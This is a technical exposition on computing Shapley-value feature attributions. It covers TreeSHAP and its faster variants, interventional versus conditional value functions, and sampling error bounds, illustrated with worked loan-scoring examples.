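Many models are sums of parts that each use only a few features. Shapley values are linear in the model, so we can explain each part separately and add up the results. A feature that a part doesn't use receives zero for that part, and leaving it out doesn't change the other features' values. We therefore need to evaluate at most 2^k coalitions for a part with k features, however many features the whole model has. Each part of a linear model uses one feature, but in a tree ensemble each part is a path from the top of a tree to one of its outputs. A path can involve twenty features or more, so trees need another technique.

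### Linear and additive models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so f(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ. Let x̄ᵢ be the mean of feature i in the background data. Under interventional SHAP, each absent feature contributes its weight times its mean:

$$v(S)=w_0+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\bar{x}_j$$

Adding feature i to a coalition replaces x̄ᵢ with xᵢ and changes nothing else. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so the average over all orders is that same number:

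$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

Suppose a linear model's score rises by half a point per £1,000 of income. If the mean income is £30,000 and the applicant earns £50,000, income's Shapley value is 10 points. Chen and colleagues call this method LinearSHAP, and its running time grows only linearly with the number of features. Baseline SHAP uses a reference value instead of the mean.

The formula holds even if income and debt are correlated, because interventional SHAP ignores the correlation. Conditional SHAP accounts for it, so learning the applicant's income also changes the expected debt, and income's contribution again depends on which features are already present. Correlated LinearSHAP estimates the conditional values by assuming the data are multivariate Gaussian.

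An additive model replaces each term wᵢxᵢ with a curve gᵢ(xᵢ). By the same argument, the feature's Shapley value is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the background data. *Factorization machines* add a term for every pair of features, and Van den Broeck and colleagues list them among the tractable models when features are independent. A model with 60 features has 1,770 pairs, and each pair has only four coalitions, so the pair terms need 7,080 small calculations.

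### Log-odds or probability

LinearSHAP gives the Shapley values for the log-odds of a logistic regression directly, because the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. Shapley values for the probability are hard to compute because each feature's effect depends on the values of the other features. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 95 percent only to 98 percent. A feature's marginal contribution therefore differs between coalitions, and LinearSHAP's formula no longer applies.

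Choosing log-odds makes the explanation harder to read, since an applicant who learns that income added 2 units can't tell how many percentage points that is. It can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose an applicant has log-odds of 0, which is a probability of 50 percent, and the background data contain three past applicants. The first had the same debt but a lower income, which lowered the log-odds by 6. The other two each had the same income but a higher debt, which lowered the log-odds by 2.

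| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Probability (percentage points) | 16.6 | 25.4 |

Income contributes most in log-odds because of one very large difference. In probability, that difference matters little more than the others, since a fall of 2 in log-odds already takes the applicant from 50 to 12 percent. The starting points also differ, because the average log-odds of the three past applicants correspond to a probability of 3.4 percent, while their average probability is 8.0 percent.

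### TreeSHAP on a small tree

Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced TreeSHAP in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). It has a path-dependent version, which needs no background data, and an interventional version, which does. The path-dependent version is easiest to follow on a tree with three splits:

- If income is low, the score is 20.
- If income is high and debt is high, the score is 40.
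- If income is high, debt is low and credit history is short, the score is 48.
- If income is high, debt is low and credit history is long, the score is 96.

Each of these four outcomes is a *leaf*. Suppose each split divided the training applicants who reached it in half. When a feature is absent, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by these shares. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) points out that C4.5, an older program for training decision trees, treats missing values the same way.

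Suppose an applicant has high income, low debt and a long history. With no features present, each leaf contributes its score times the share of training applicants who reached it. Adding a feature multiplies that contribution by 2 if the applicant meets the leaf's condition on the feature, because the branch no longer halves the weight, and by 0 if the applicant fails it.

| Leaf | Starting contribution | Income | Debt | History |
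|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 × 1/2 = 10 | × 0 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 40 | 40 × 1/4 = 10 | × 2 | × 0 | × 1 |
| 48 | 48 × 1/8 = 6 | × 2 | × 2 | × 0 |
| 96 | 96 × 1/8 = 12 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |

A feature that is not on the path to a leaf has a multiplier of 1, so adding the feature never changes that leaf's contribution. The leaf therefore adds nothing to the feature's Shapley value. If a path splits on the same feature twice, TreeSHAP combines the two multipliers into one.

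Now consider income at the last leaf. Adding income doubles the contribution, so the gain equals whatever the contribution was before: 12 with neither of the other features present, 24 with one and 48 with both. We can collect these cases by size without listing the coalitions, by giving each of the other features a factor of "1 plus its multiplier times y" and multiplying out:

$$(1+2y)(1+2y)=1+4y+4y^2$$

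The coefficient of y^k is the total over all coalitions of k features. The Shapley weights for three features are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so income receives 12 × (1/3 + 4/6 + 4/3) = 28. The same calculation for every leaf and feature gives the attributions:

| Leaf | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | −15 | 0 |
| 48 | 4 | 4 | −14 |
| 96 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| **Total** | **27** | **17** | **14** |

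The totals add up to 58, which is the applicant's score of 96 minus the starting score of 38.

A path with 20 features has about a million coalitions but only 21 coalition sizes. TreeSHAP carries a list with one entry per size down the tree and updates it at each split. At each leaf, it removes each feature's factor from the list in turn, which takes about D steps per feature in a tree of depth D. A path has up to D features, so each leaf takes up to about D² steps. For T trees with L leaves each, the running time is proportional to TLD². *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives TLM2^M for the direct method with M features. With 1,000 trees of 64 leaves, depth 6 and 50 features, TreeSHAP takes about 2.3 million steps and the direct method takes about 3.6 × 10^21.

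### Faster versions for deep trees

TreeSHAP processes each leaf separately even though neighbouring leaves share most of their paths. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reduced the time per tree from LD² to LD by adding up the polynomials of all the leaves below a split and applying the Shapley weights once to the sum. Polynomials for paths with different numbers of features need different weights, so the algorithm multiplies the shorter ones by 1 + y before adding them. This is equivalent to adding a dummy feature, one with a multiplier of 1, so it changes no attribution. In a comparison on five text-classification datasets in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per instance and Linear TreeShap took 7 to 87.

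Linear TreeShap is exact in theory, but rounding errors make it inexact on a computer. It stores each polynomial as a list of its values at chosen points, so applying the Shapley weights requires inverting a Vandermonde matrix, the same kind that converts averages to SHAP values in the hardness proof. In deep trees, this inversion magnifies rounding errors. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found that Linear TreeShap's errors were up to 10^15 times larger than those of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

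TreeGrad-Shap avoids the matrix by replacing the sum over coalition sizes with an integral. Imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If income arrives at time p, each other feature is already there with probability p. Averaging over p gives the Shapley value, so for a leaf with starting contribution R and multipliers q,

$$\phi_i=R\,(q_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p+pq_j)\,dp$$

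For income at the last leaf, this is 12 times the integral of (1 + p)², which is again 28. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, computes the integral of a polynomial exactly from its values at a few points, about half as many as the path has features.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that eight points were enough in practice to reach the precision of the output numbers, even in very deep trees. The work at each node then no longer grows with depth. They timed both algorithms on models trained with XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles. These are some of the times for explaining 1,000 instances on a CPU:

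| Dataset | Trees | Depth | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 6 | 0.046 s | 0.021 s |
| Adult | 1,000 | 16 | 7.8 s | 1.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 16 | 51.8 s | 5.6 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 52 | 8.3 s | 0.8 s |

Across the twelve models, the speed-up ranged from 1.06 to 10.59 times, with a median of 3.84. The new method was also more accurate on very deep trees; TreeSHAP becomes unstable beyond depth 32. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version into the library as a replacement for TreeSHAP.

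### The interventional version

Interventional TreeSHAP compares the applicant with one background row at a time. At each split on the path to a leaf, it checks which of the two meets the condition. If both do, the path continues whether or not the feature is in the coalition. If only the applicant does, the feature must be in the coalition for the path to continue, and if only the row does, it must be absent. If neither does, no coalition reaches the leaf.

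Suppose reaching a leaf with score s requires a particular features to be present and b others to be absent. As features arrive in random order, the leaf switches on when the last of the a features arrives, provided none of the b features is there yet. It switches off when the first of the b features arrives, provided all a are already there. Counting the orders gives a closed form, which Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, use in their algorithm WOODELF:

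$$\text{each of the } a:\ \frac{s}{a\binom{a+b}{a}}\qquad \text{each of the } b:\ \frac{-s}{b\binom{a+b}{b}}$$

The same tree and applicant can be compared with a background row that has low income, high debt and a long history, and scores 20. Coalitions reach the leaf with score 20 only when income is absent, so income receives −20. They reach the leaf with score 40 when income is present and debt is absent, so income receives 20 and debt −20. No coalition reaches the leaf for short histories, because the applicant and the background row both have long ones. The leaf with score 96 requires both income and debt to be present, so each receives 48. The totals are 48 for income, 28 for debt and 0 for history, which add up to 96 − 20.

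Repeating this for every pair of applicant and background row is slow when there are many of both. But a leaf's contribution depends only on which conditions on its path the applicant and the background row each meet, and a path with six splits has only 64 patterns of met and unmet conditions. WOODELF counts once how many background rows have each pattern, calculates the attributions for each possible applicant pattern, and then looks up the result for each applicant. Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on the KDD Cup 1999 network-intrusion data, with 3 million instances, 5 million background rows and 100 trees of depth 6. They estimated that the SHAP library's algorithm would take 8 years. PLTreeShap, an algorithm from 2023, took 44 minutes, and WOODELF took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. They note that the SHAP library used only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset,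 without warning the user.

WOODELF slows down on deep trees because each feature on a path allows three useful combinations of applicant and row, giving 729 combinations at depth 6 and 531,441 at depth 12. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) removes one of the three. A leaf for which a feature doesn't matter equals the sum of a leaf that requires the feature and a leaf that forbids it, so the algorithm can derive that case from the other two. This cut the running time of a task at depth 12 from 58 minutes to under 2, and extended the method to depth 21 on a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory.

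The running times below are for n instances and, in the interventional version, m background rows.

| Algorithm | Version | Running time proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | nTLD² |
| Linear TreeShap | Path-dependent | nTLD |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP, eight points | Path-dependent | nTL |
| TreeSHAP | Interventional | nmTLD |
| WOODELF | Interventional | mTL + nTLD + TL·3^D·D |
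| WOODELF-HD | Interventional | mTL + nTLD + TL·2^D·D² |

### What the path-dependent version gets wrong

Interventional TreeSHAP computes interventional SHAP values exactly. Path-dependent TreeSHAP was meant to compute conditional SHAP values, but its rule for absent features does not give the conditional average. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this with a dataset of six rows and two features. As a loan example, suppose two past applicants had low income and high debt (score 10), one had low income and low debt (20), one had high income and high debt (30), and two had high income and low debt (60). The tree splits on income first and then on debt.

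For the coalition containing only low debt, the conditional value is 46.7, the average score of the three past applicants with low debt (20, 60 and 60). TreeSHAP gives 40 instead. It starts at the income split, where half of all applicants went each way, so it weights 20 and 60 equally even though applicants with low debt are more likely to have high incomes. For the coalition containing only high income, TreeSHAP gives the correct value, 50, because it follows the high-income branch first and then weights the scores for high and low debt by their shares within that branch.

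The result therefore depends on the order of the splits. A tree that splits on debt first can give every applicant the same score and still produce different attributions. For an applicant with high income and low debt, they are:

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income split first | 19.2 | 9.2 |
| Path-dependent, debt split first | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Conditional | 15.8 | 12.5 |
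| Interventional | 16.7 | 11.7 |

The path-dependent version even reverses which feature matters more between the two trees, although they compute the same function. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes TreeSHAP as exact, which is true if the traversal rule serves as the value function. But TreeSHAP only approximates conditional SHAP values, and Chen and colleagues classify it as an approximation.

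No polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact conditional SHAP values for distributions stored as trees unless P = NP. Van den Broeck and colleagues turn any dataset into a tree that has one path for each distinct row and stores the row's frequency at the end. The tree is at most about twice the size of the dataset, so an efficient algorithm for these trees would also efficiently compute exact conditional SHAP values for datasets, which is #P-hard.

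### Circuits and tensor trains

A Boolean circuit computes a yes-or-no decision from yes-or-no features through AND, OR and NOT gates. It is *decomposable* if the inputs to each AND gate never share a feature, and *deterministic* if at most one input to each OR gate can be true at a time. When features are also independent, the probability that a gate outputs "yes" is the product of its inputs' probabilities for an AND gate and their sum for an OR gate. One pass through the circuit therefore gives the average decision, and SHAP values can be computed from such averages because the two problems are equivalent. Arenas and colleagues also give a direct polynomial-time algorithm, which covers yes-or-no decision trees and several kinds of binary decision diagram, which are like trees whose branches can merge. The algorithm extends to features with any finite number of values. Both conditions are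 necessary. For example, a policy that accepts applicants with "high income and low debt" or "long history and a guarantor" is not deterministic, since some applicants satisfy both alternatives. If each feature is "yes" half the time, adding the two probabilities gives 1/2, but the policy accepts only 7/16 of applicants. This can be fixed by rewriting the second alternative to exclude anyone who satisfies the first, but no fast method can rewrite every policy this way unless P = NP.

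Tensor trains, the chains of small arrays that make narrow binarized networks tractable, can also store the outputs of other models. Each feature has one matrix for each of its possible values, and multiplying the matrices for an applicant's values gives the model's output. As with other sums of products, we can average over an independent absent feature by averaging its matrices before multiplying, without listing the combinations of values. The Shapley weights also form a tensor train, because finding a coalition's weight only requires counting its members along the chain. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues combine the two chains to compute exact interventional SHAP values, even for dependent features if a tensor train can represent their distribution. Decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks all convert to tensor trains. Parallel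 processors can also multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, reducing a chain of 60 to a single matrix in six rounds.

Exact methods also exist for some Gaussian processes, graph neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) lists these and adds a method for causal models, in which a coalition's value is the expected outcome when its features are set by intervention. If income affects loan repayment only through debt, setting income makes no difference once debt is fixed, so the coalitions "debt" and "income and debt" have the same value. The algorithm evaluates only one coalition from each such group. The number of groups ranges from about n to 2^n depending on the causal graph, and was typically well below 2^n in the graphs that Witter and colleagues learned from real datasets.

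## How absent features are filled in, and what that does to the scores

An exact algorithm for Shapley values computes the sum over coalitions exactly, but the value function inside the sum is usually an estimate, because it averages the model's output over a population and only a sample is available. Evaluating every coalition does not reduce this sampling error.

### One reference row or many

Baseline SHAP avoids the problem by filling in absent features from a single reference row. It needs one model run per coalition and has no sampling error, but every attribution is relative to that row. Sarpong and Commey list the all-zeros input and the population mean among the common choices. Either can describe an impossible applicant. For example, if home ownership is coded as 0 or 1 and half of past applicants own their home, the mean is 0.5, a value no applicant can have.

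Every background row adds computation to interventional SHAP, and background samples are often small. The SHAP library uses as few as 100 rows, and published comparisons of estimators use 250 or 1,000 per coalition.

An interventional Shapley value is the average of the baseline values computed against each row. If those values have standard deviation s, their average over m randomly chosen rows has a standard error of s/√m. In the linear model of the last section, the score rose by half a point per £1,000 of income, and income's Shapley value was 10 points. If background incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, the standard error is 1 point with 100 rows, 0.3 with 1,000 and 0.1 with 10,000. For tree ensembles, WOODELF makes it practical to use millions of rows. For a model that we can only query, each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many model runs.

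Clustering reduces the number of background rows. The SHAP library can group the rows with k-means clustering and replace each group with its centre, weighted by the group's size. Replacing 1,000 rows with 20 centres cuts the number of model evaluations by a factor of 50. For a linear model, the centres give the same result as the full set of rows, because their weighted mean is the mean of the rows. For other models, they introduce a bias. Suppose a model gives 100 points for an income of at least £35,000 and none otherwise, and one cluster contains two applicants with incomes of £20,000 and £40,000. Their average score is 50, but the centre of the cluster, at £30,000, scores 0. This bias would shrink with more clusters but not with more coalitions.

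### Estimating the conditional distribution

The obvious way to estimate a coalition's value in conditional SHAP is to use the past applicants who match the instance on all the present features, but there may be none if one of those features, such as income, is continuous. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) propose several ways around this in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*.

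One approach is to accept rows that nearly match the instance. For each coalition, it measures each row's distance D from the instance on the present features and weights the row by exp(−D²/2σ²). When σ is small, the estimate is noisy because it depends on a few close matches. As σ grows, dissimilar rows count more and the estimate approaches the interventional value. Near matches become rare as the coalition grows.

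Another is to assume that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which has a formula for every conditional distribution. With S the present features and A the absent ones, the conditional mean and covariance are

$$\mu_{A|S}=\mu_A+\Sigma_{AS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{A|S}=\Sigma_{AA}-\Sigma_{AS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SA}$$

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances in the training data. Suppose incomes average £30,000 with a standard deviation of £10,000, debts average £12,000 with a standard deviation of £4,000, and their correlation is −0.5. An applicant who earns £50,000 is two standard deviations above the mean income, so the expected debt is one standard deviation below the mean debt, or £8,000, with a standard deviation of about £3,500. The method draws random debts from this distribution and averages the model's output over them. For features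 that are far from Gaussian, a *Gaussian copula* converts each feature to a Gaussian scale according to its rank in the data, samples on that scale and converts back.

Generative methods learn the distribution without assuming its shape. Olsen, Glad and colleagues tested two in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023). The first fits a conditional inference tree for each coalition, which groups the training rows by their present features, and draws absent values from the instance's group. The second trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network, to fill in randomly hidden features, so a single network serves all coalitions.

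Regression methods estimate v(S) without modeling the distribution of the features. The conditional average is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error, so any regression that predicts the model's output from the present features estimates v(S). Fitting a separate regression for each coalition requires 254 regressions for 8 features and 65,534 for 16. A *surrogate* is a single regression that covers all the coalitions by taking rows with some features masked. Applying every mask to 1,000 rows produces 254,000 training rows for 8 features and 65.5 million for 16. Frye and colleagues' surrogate, a neural network, avoids the need for this full set by drawing random masks during training.

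Olsen and colleagues timed these methods on a fairly slow model built from smooth curves, with 8 features and 1,000 training rows.

| Method | Fitting | Explaining 250 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Background rows, ignoring dependence | 5 s | 36 min |
| Nearest rows | 4 s | 9 min |
| Gaussian | under 0.1 s | 37 min |
| Gaussian copula | under 0.1 s | 41 min |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 s | 14 min |
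| Variational autoencoder | 56 s | 38 min |
| Separate random forests | 59 min | 5 s |
| Surrogate, boosted trees | 39 s | 0.4 s |
| Surrogate, Frye and colleagues' network | 13 h 57 min | 2 s |

The methods that draw samples spend most of their time running the model. With 250 samples for each instance and coalition, they need up to 15.9 million runs, which took about 35 minutes here but would take 3 seconds with a linear model. Accounting for dependence therefore added little to the Gaussian method's running time. Regression runs the model only on the training rows, so it saves time when there are many instances to explain.

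No estimator is the most accurate in every setting. The Gaussian method did very well in Olsen and colleagues' simulations, but the simulated data were Gaussian. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend a generative method or a regression of the same form as the model being explained. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN can serve as a new regression for each coalition without retraining, and it was the most accurate method in most cases and only marginally behind in the rest. Users still can't tell how far off their estimates are. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), even shapr, a software package that offers many of these estimators, provides no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

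In one test with ten dependent features, Aas and colleagues found a mean absolute error of 0.377 for the Gaussian method. The error fell to 0.199 when they used nearest rows for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian method for larger ones. KernelSHAP, which ignores dependence, had an error of 1.182. They measured all three errors against the true conditional values. KernelSHAP estimates interventional values, so most of its error probably comes from the difference between the two definitions.

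That gap can reverse the sign of a score. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional estimate lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

### A feature the model never uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the definitions on a model that ignores one of two correlated features. Suppose a loan model gives 100 points for a high income and 0 for a low one, and does not use home ownership. Half of past applicants have a high income, half own a home, and 90 percent have both or neither. The applicant whose score is being explained has both.

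| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no features present | 50 | 50 |
| Value with income present | 100 | 100 |
| Value with home present | 50 | 90 |
| Value with both present | 100 | 100 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **50** | **30** |
| **Shapley value of home** | **0** | **20** |

The two columns differ in one coalition, where we know only that the applicant owns a home. For that coalition, the conditional version assigns a 90 percent probability to a high income, while the interventional version draws income from all past applicants, regardless of home ownership. In Janzing and colleagues' original example, the two features always agree, so the conditional version splits the credit equally, with 25 points each.

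The dummy axiom still holds, although it seems not to, because it applies to the *value function* rather than the model, and home ownership adds 40 points to the empty coalition.

### Explaining the program or the population

Janzing and colleagues consider this a flaw in conditional SHAP. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To measure an input's effect, we set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone, regardless of how income and home ownership are related in the real world. The interventional value function is the average output under such an intervention. They conclude that Lundberg and Lee's shortcut of ignoring dependence was correct, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

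Aas and colleagues argue that interventional explanations may be very wrong when features are dependent. The main objection is that filling in features independently creates mixed rows unlike any real data. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old loan applicant whose data include a "life stage" determined by age. Keeping the applicant's age and taking the other values from a 63-year-old produces a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". The training data contain no such person, so the model's output for that row is unreliable. Life stage ranked as the top feature in this example, even though the computation used every coalition and every background row.

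RelShap repairs the mixed rows by enforcing rules of this kind, which it extracts from the database or the data. If age is 35, life stage must be "middle", and only the remaining features come from the background row. After this repair, life stage scored zero and age became the top feature. Which score for life stage is better depends on the question. The original non-zero score shows that the model responds to life stage, because interventional SHAP gives zero to any feature the model ignores. Once the rows have to be consistent, though, life stage gets no credit of its own for this applicant.

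Suppose every real applicant to two banks either has a high income and owns a home, or has neither. One bank's model scores only income and the other's scores only home ownership, but both give each real applicant the same score. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 25 points at both banks. Interventional SHAP gives all 50 points to income at the first bank and all 50 to home ownership at the second. It correctly describes two different models, but their scores differ only for combinations of income and home ownership that no real applicant has.

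### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional version for finding out how a particular model behaves and the conditional version for using the model to learn about the world.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" tests the first case with a logistic regression that predicts defaults on LendingClub loans. It ranks each applicant's features by Shapley value and sets them to their mean one at a time, in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. For this model, the result follows almost directly from LinearSHAP's formula, which gives exactly the change in the log-odds when a feature moves to its mean. The test also changed each feature alone, whereas a real applicant who raises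 their income may change their debt as well.

For the second case, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional version ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top, because it gives credit to genes that the lasso left out. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net also helped, because an elastic net spreads its weights over correlated genes.

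Conditional attributions also depend on which unused features are included in the explanation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the features to be explained, it received credit and the features the model did use received less. This effect could be used to detect a model's reliance on stand-ins for an omitted sensitive feature, although a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

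Other proposals are meant to keep both kinds of information. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) presents a decomposition that unifies the two versions. Linearity gives a simple split of this kind. The conditional value function is the interventional one plus a remainder, so each conditional score is the interventional score plus the remainder's score. In the example with 90 percent agreement, income's 30 points are 50 from the model minus 20 from the correlation, and home ownership's 20 points are 0 from the model plus 20 from the correlation.

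*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces both definitions with the effect of changing a feature in the real world, where other features may change as a result. If income leads people to buy homes and not the reverse, giving someone a home doesn't change their income, and home ownership receives zero, as in the interventional version. If owning a home raised people's incomes, and this explained the whole correlation, home ownership would receive 20, as in the conditional version. This approach requires knowledge of what causes what, which banks rarely have.

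### When exact scores mislead

Some critics object to Shapley values under any of these definitions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the mathematics has properties we might not want in an explanation, and that the scores don't match what people expect explanations to do. The paper advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Writing partly in reply, Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that having two value functions is not a fatal flaw, since each has a meaning in its proper context.

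*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives a sharper test, based on what guarantees a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if their values fix the prediction whatever the other features are. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. The paper shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

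For example, suppose a bank adds 1 percentage point of interest for anyone in an employer's loan scheme. For everyone else, it adds nothing if their debt is low and 4 points if it is high. An applicant in the scheme with low debt pays 1 point extra, and their debt is irrelevant because membership alone guarantees this. Suppose also that half of applicants are in the scheme and half have high debt, and that the two are independent.

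| Features present | Average surcharge |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| Scheme | 1 |
| Low debt | 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

Adding membership to the empty coalition lowers the surcharge by 0.5, and adding it to low debt raises the surcharge by 0.5, so membership's Shapley value is 0. Low debt's is −0.5. The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional versions give the same values, and the choice between them does not explain this result.

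One reply is that the scores measure something different, namely how the average surcharge changes as we learn the applicant's features. Low debt does lower that average when we don't know about the scheme. Another is that the problem comes from treating the surcharge as a quantity. If we explain only whether the surcharge is 1 point, the score is 0.5 for membership and 0 for debt. But this doesn't help with models whose output is already yes or no. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in such models too, with any number of features. The proofs establish that bad cases exist, but the paper leaves how often trained models behave this way to future research.

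A more thorough repair is to change the value function so that a coalition is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then adds nothing to any coalition and receives zero. In the example, membership receives 1 and debt 0. However, the new value function can be hard to compute. Finding the value of the empty coalition for an accepted applicant means determining whether the model accepts every possible applicant, which is coNP-complete for approval policies that list alternatives but easy for a single decision tree. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a different measure that also respects relevance and is expected to be efficient to compute for decision trees, among other settings.

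### How much precision is worth paying for

Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. In the example of the unused feature, changing the value function moved 20 points from one feature to another, and more computation would not have reduced that difference.

Once the definition is settled, error from the background rows limits how much it helps to sample more coalitions. Suppose the background rows contribute a standard error of 1 point and random sampling of coalitions contributes an independent error of 0.5. The combined error is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 points. Sampling a hundred times as many coalitions would cut the 0.5 to 0.05 but reduce the combined error only to 1.00. Using four times as many background rows instead would reduce it to 0.71 with much less computation.

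The difference between two applicants' scores can be more precise than either score if both use the same background rows. In a linear model, an error in the estimated mean income shifts both applicants' income scores by the same amount, so the difference between those scores is exact even with a single background row.

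## Estimating Shapley values by random sampling

We cannot evaluate every coalition for a model with 60 features and no special structure, whichever value function we choose. But a Shapley value is an average over feature orders, so we can estimate it from a random sample of orders. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1960, when Mann and Shapley used it to analyse voting in the US Electoral College.

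### Permutation sampling

The basic algorithm needs only the ability to run the model:

1. Draw an order of the features at random, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the features one at a time in that order, evaluating v after each addition.
3. Record each change in v as the contribution of the feature just added.
4. Repeat for M orders and average each feature's contributions.

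Adding the features one at a time in a given order yields a contribution for every feature. The value after one addition is also the value before the next, so an order of n features requires n + 1 coalition values. The empty and full coalitions are the same in every order, so each order after the first requires only n − 1 new values.

Suppose that in the loan example we draw the orders I, D, H and I, H, D. Income adds 20 both times, debt adds 30 and then 50, and history adds 20 and then 0. Averaging gives estimates of 20, 40 and 10, while the true values are 30, 30 and 10. The estimates still add up to 70, because every order starts at 10 and ends at 80.

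The estimates are unbiased because every order is equally likely, so a feature's expected contribution in a random order is its average over all n! orders, which is its Shapley value. If a feature's contributions have standard deviation σ across orders, the estimate from M orders has a standard error of σ/√M. Income's contribution is 20 in half of the orders and 40 in the other half, so σ is 10, and the standard error is 1 point after 100 orders and 0.1 after 10,000.

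### How many orders are enough

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, use Hoeffding's inequality to limit how often a large error can occur. The inequality covers independent random quantities that each lie within an interval of length r. If we add up M of them, the probability that the sum misses its expected value by t or more is at most 2exp(−2t²/(Mr²)). An average misses by ε when the sum misses by Mε, so for one feature

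$$\Pr\left(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2M\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

The probability that at least one of n estimates misses is at most n times this bound. That holds even though the contributions within one order are related, so all features can share the same orders. Setting the total to δ and solving for M gives

$$M\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

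If the model returns a probability, every contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For 20 features and 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is ln 800, or about 6.68, and M must be at least 13.37/ε².

| Features | Largest error | Orders | Coalition values needed | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 5,300 | 102,000 | 1 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | 134,000 | 2.5 million | 1 million |
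| 60 | 0.05 | 6,200 | 367,000 | 1.2 quintillion |
| 60 | 0.01 | 156,000 | 9.2 million | 1.2 quintillion |

With 20 features, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 by sampling takes more work than computing the exact answer. With 60 features, exact computation is infeasible, but sampling takes only seconds at a million coalitions per second. The number of sampled orders needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

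With 100 background rows, each coalition value takes 100 model calls, so 5,300 orders of 20 features take about 10 million. Another method needs far fewer calls because it draws one random background row for each order and uses it throughout that order. The empty coalition's value then changes with the row, so each order takes 20 calls, for a total of about 107,000. The estimate remains unbiased because an interventional Shapley value is an average of baseline Shapley values over rows. The contributions still lie between −1 and 1, so the same bound applies. If each row is drawn afresh from the population, the bound also covers the error from the choice of background rows.

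*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an equivalent bound with an extra term for approximation error in the value function. If every coalition value is within 0.02 of its true value, each Shapley value can be off by a further 0.04, however many orders we draw.

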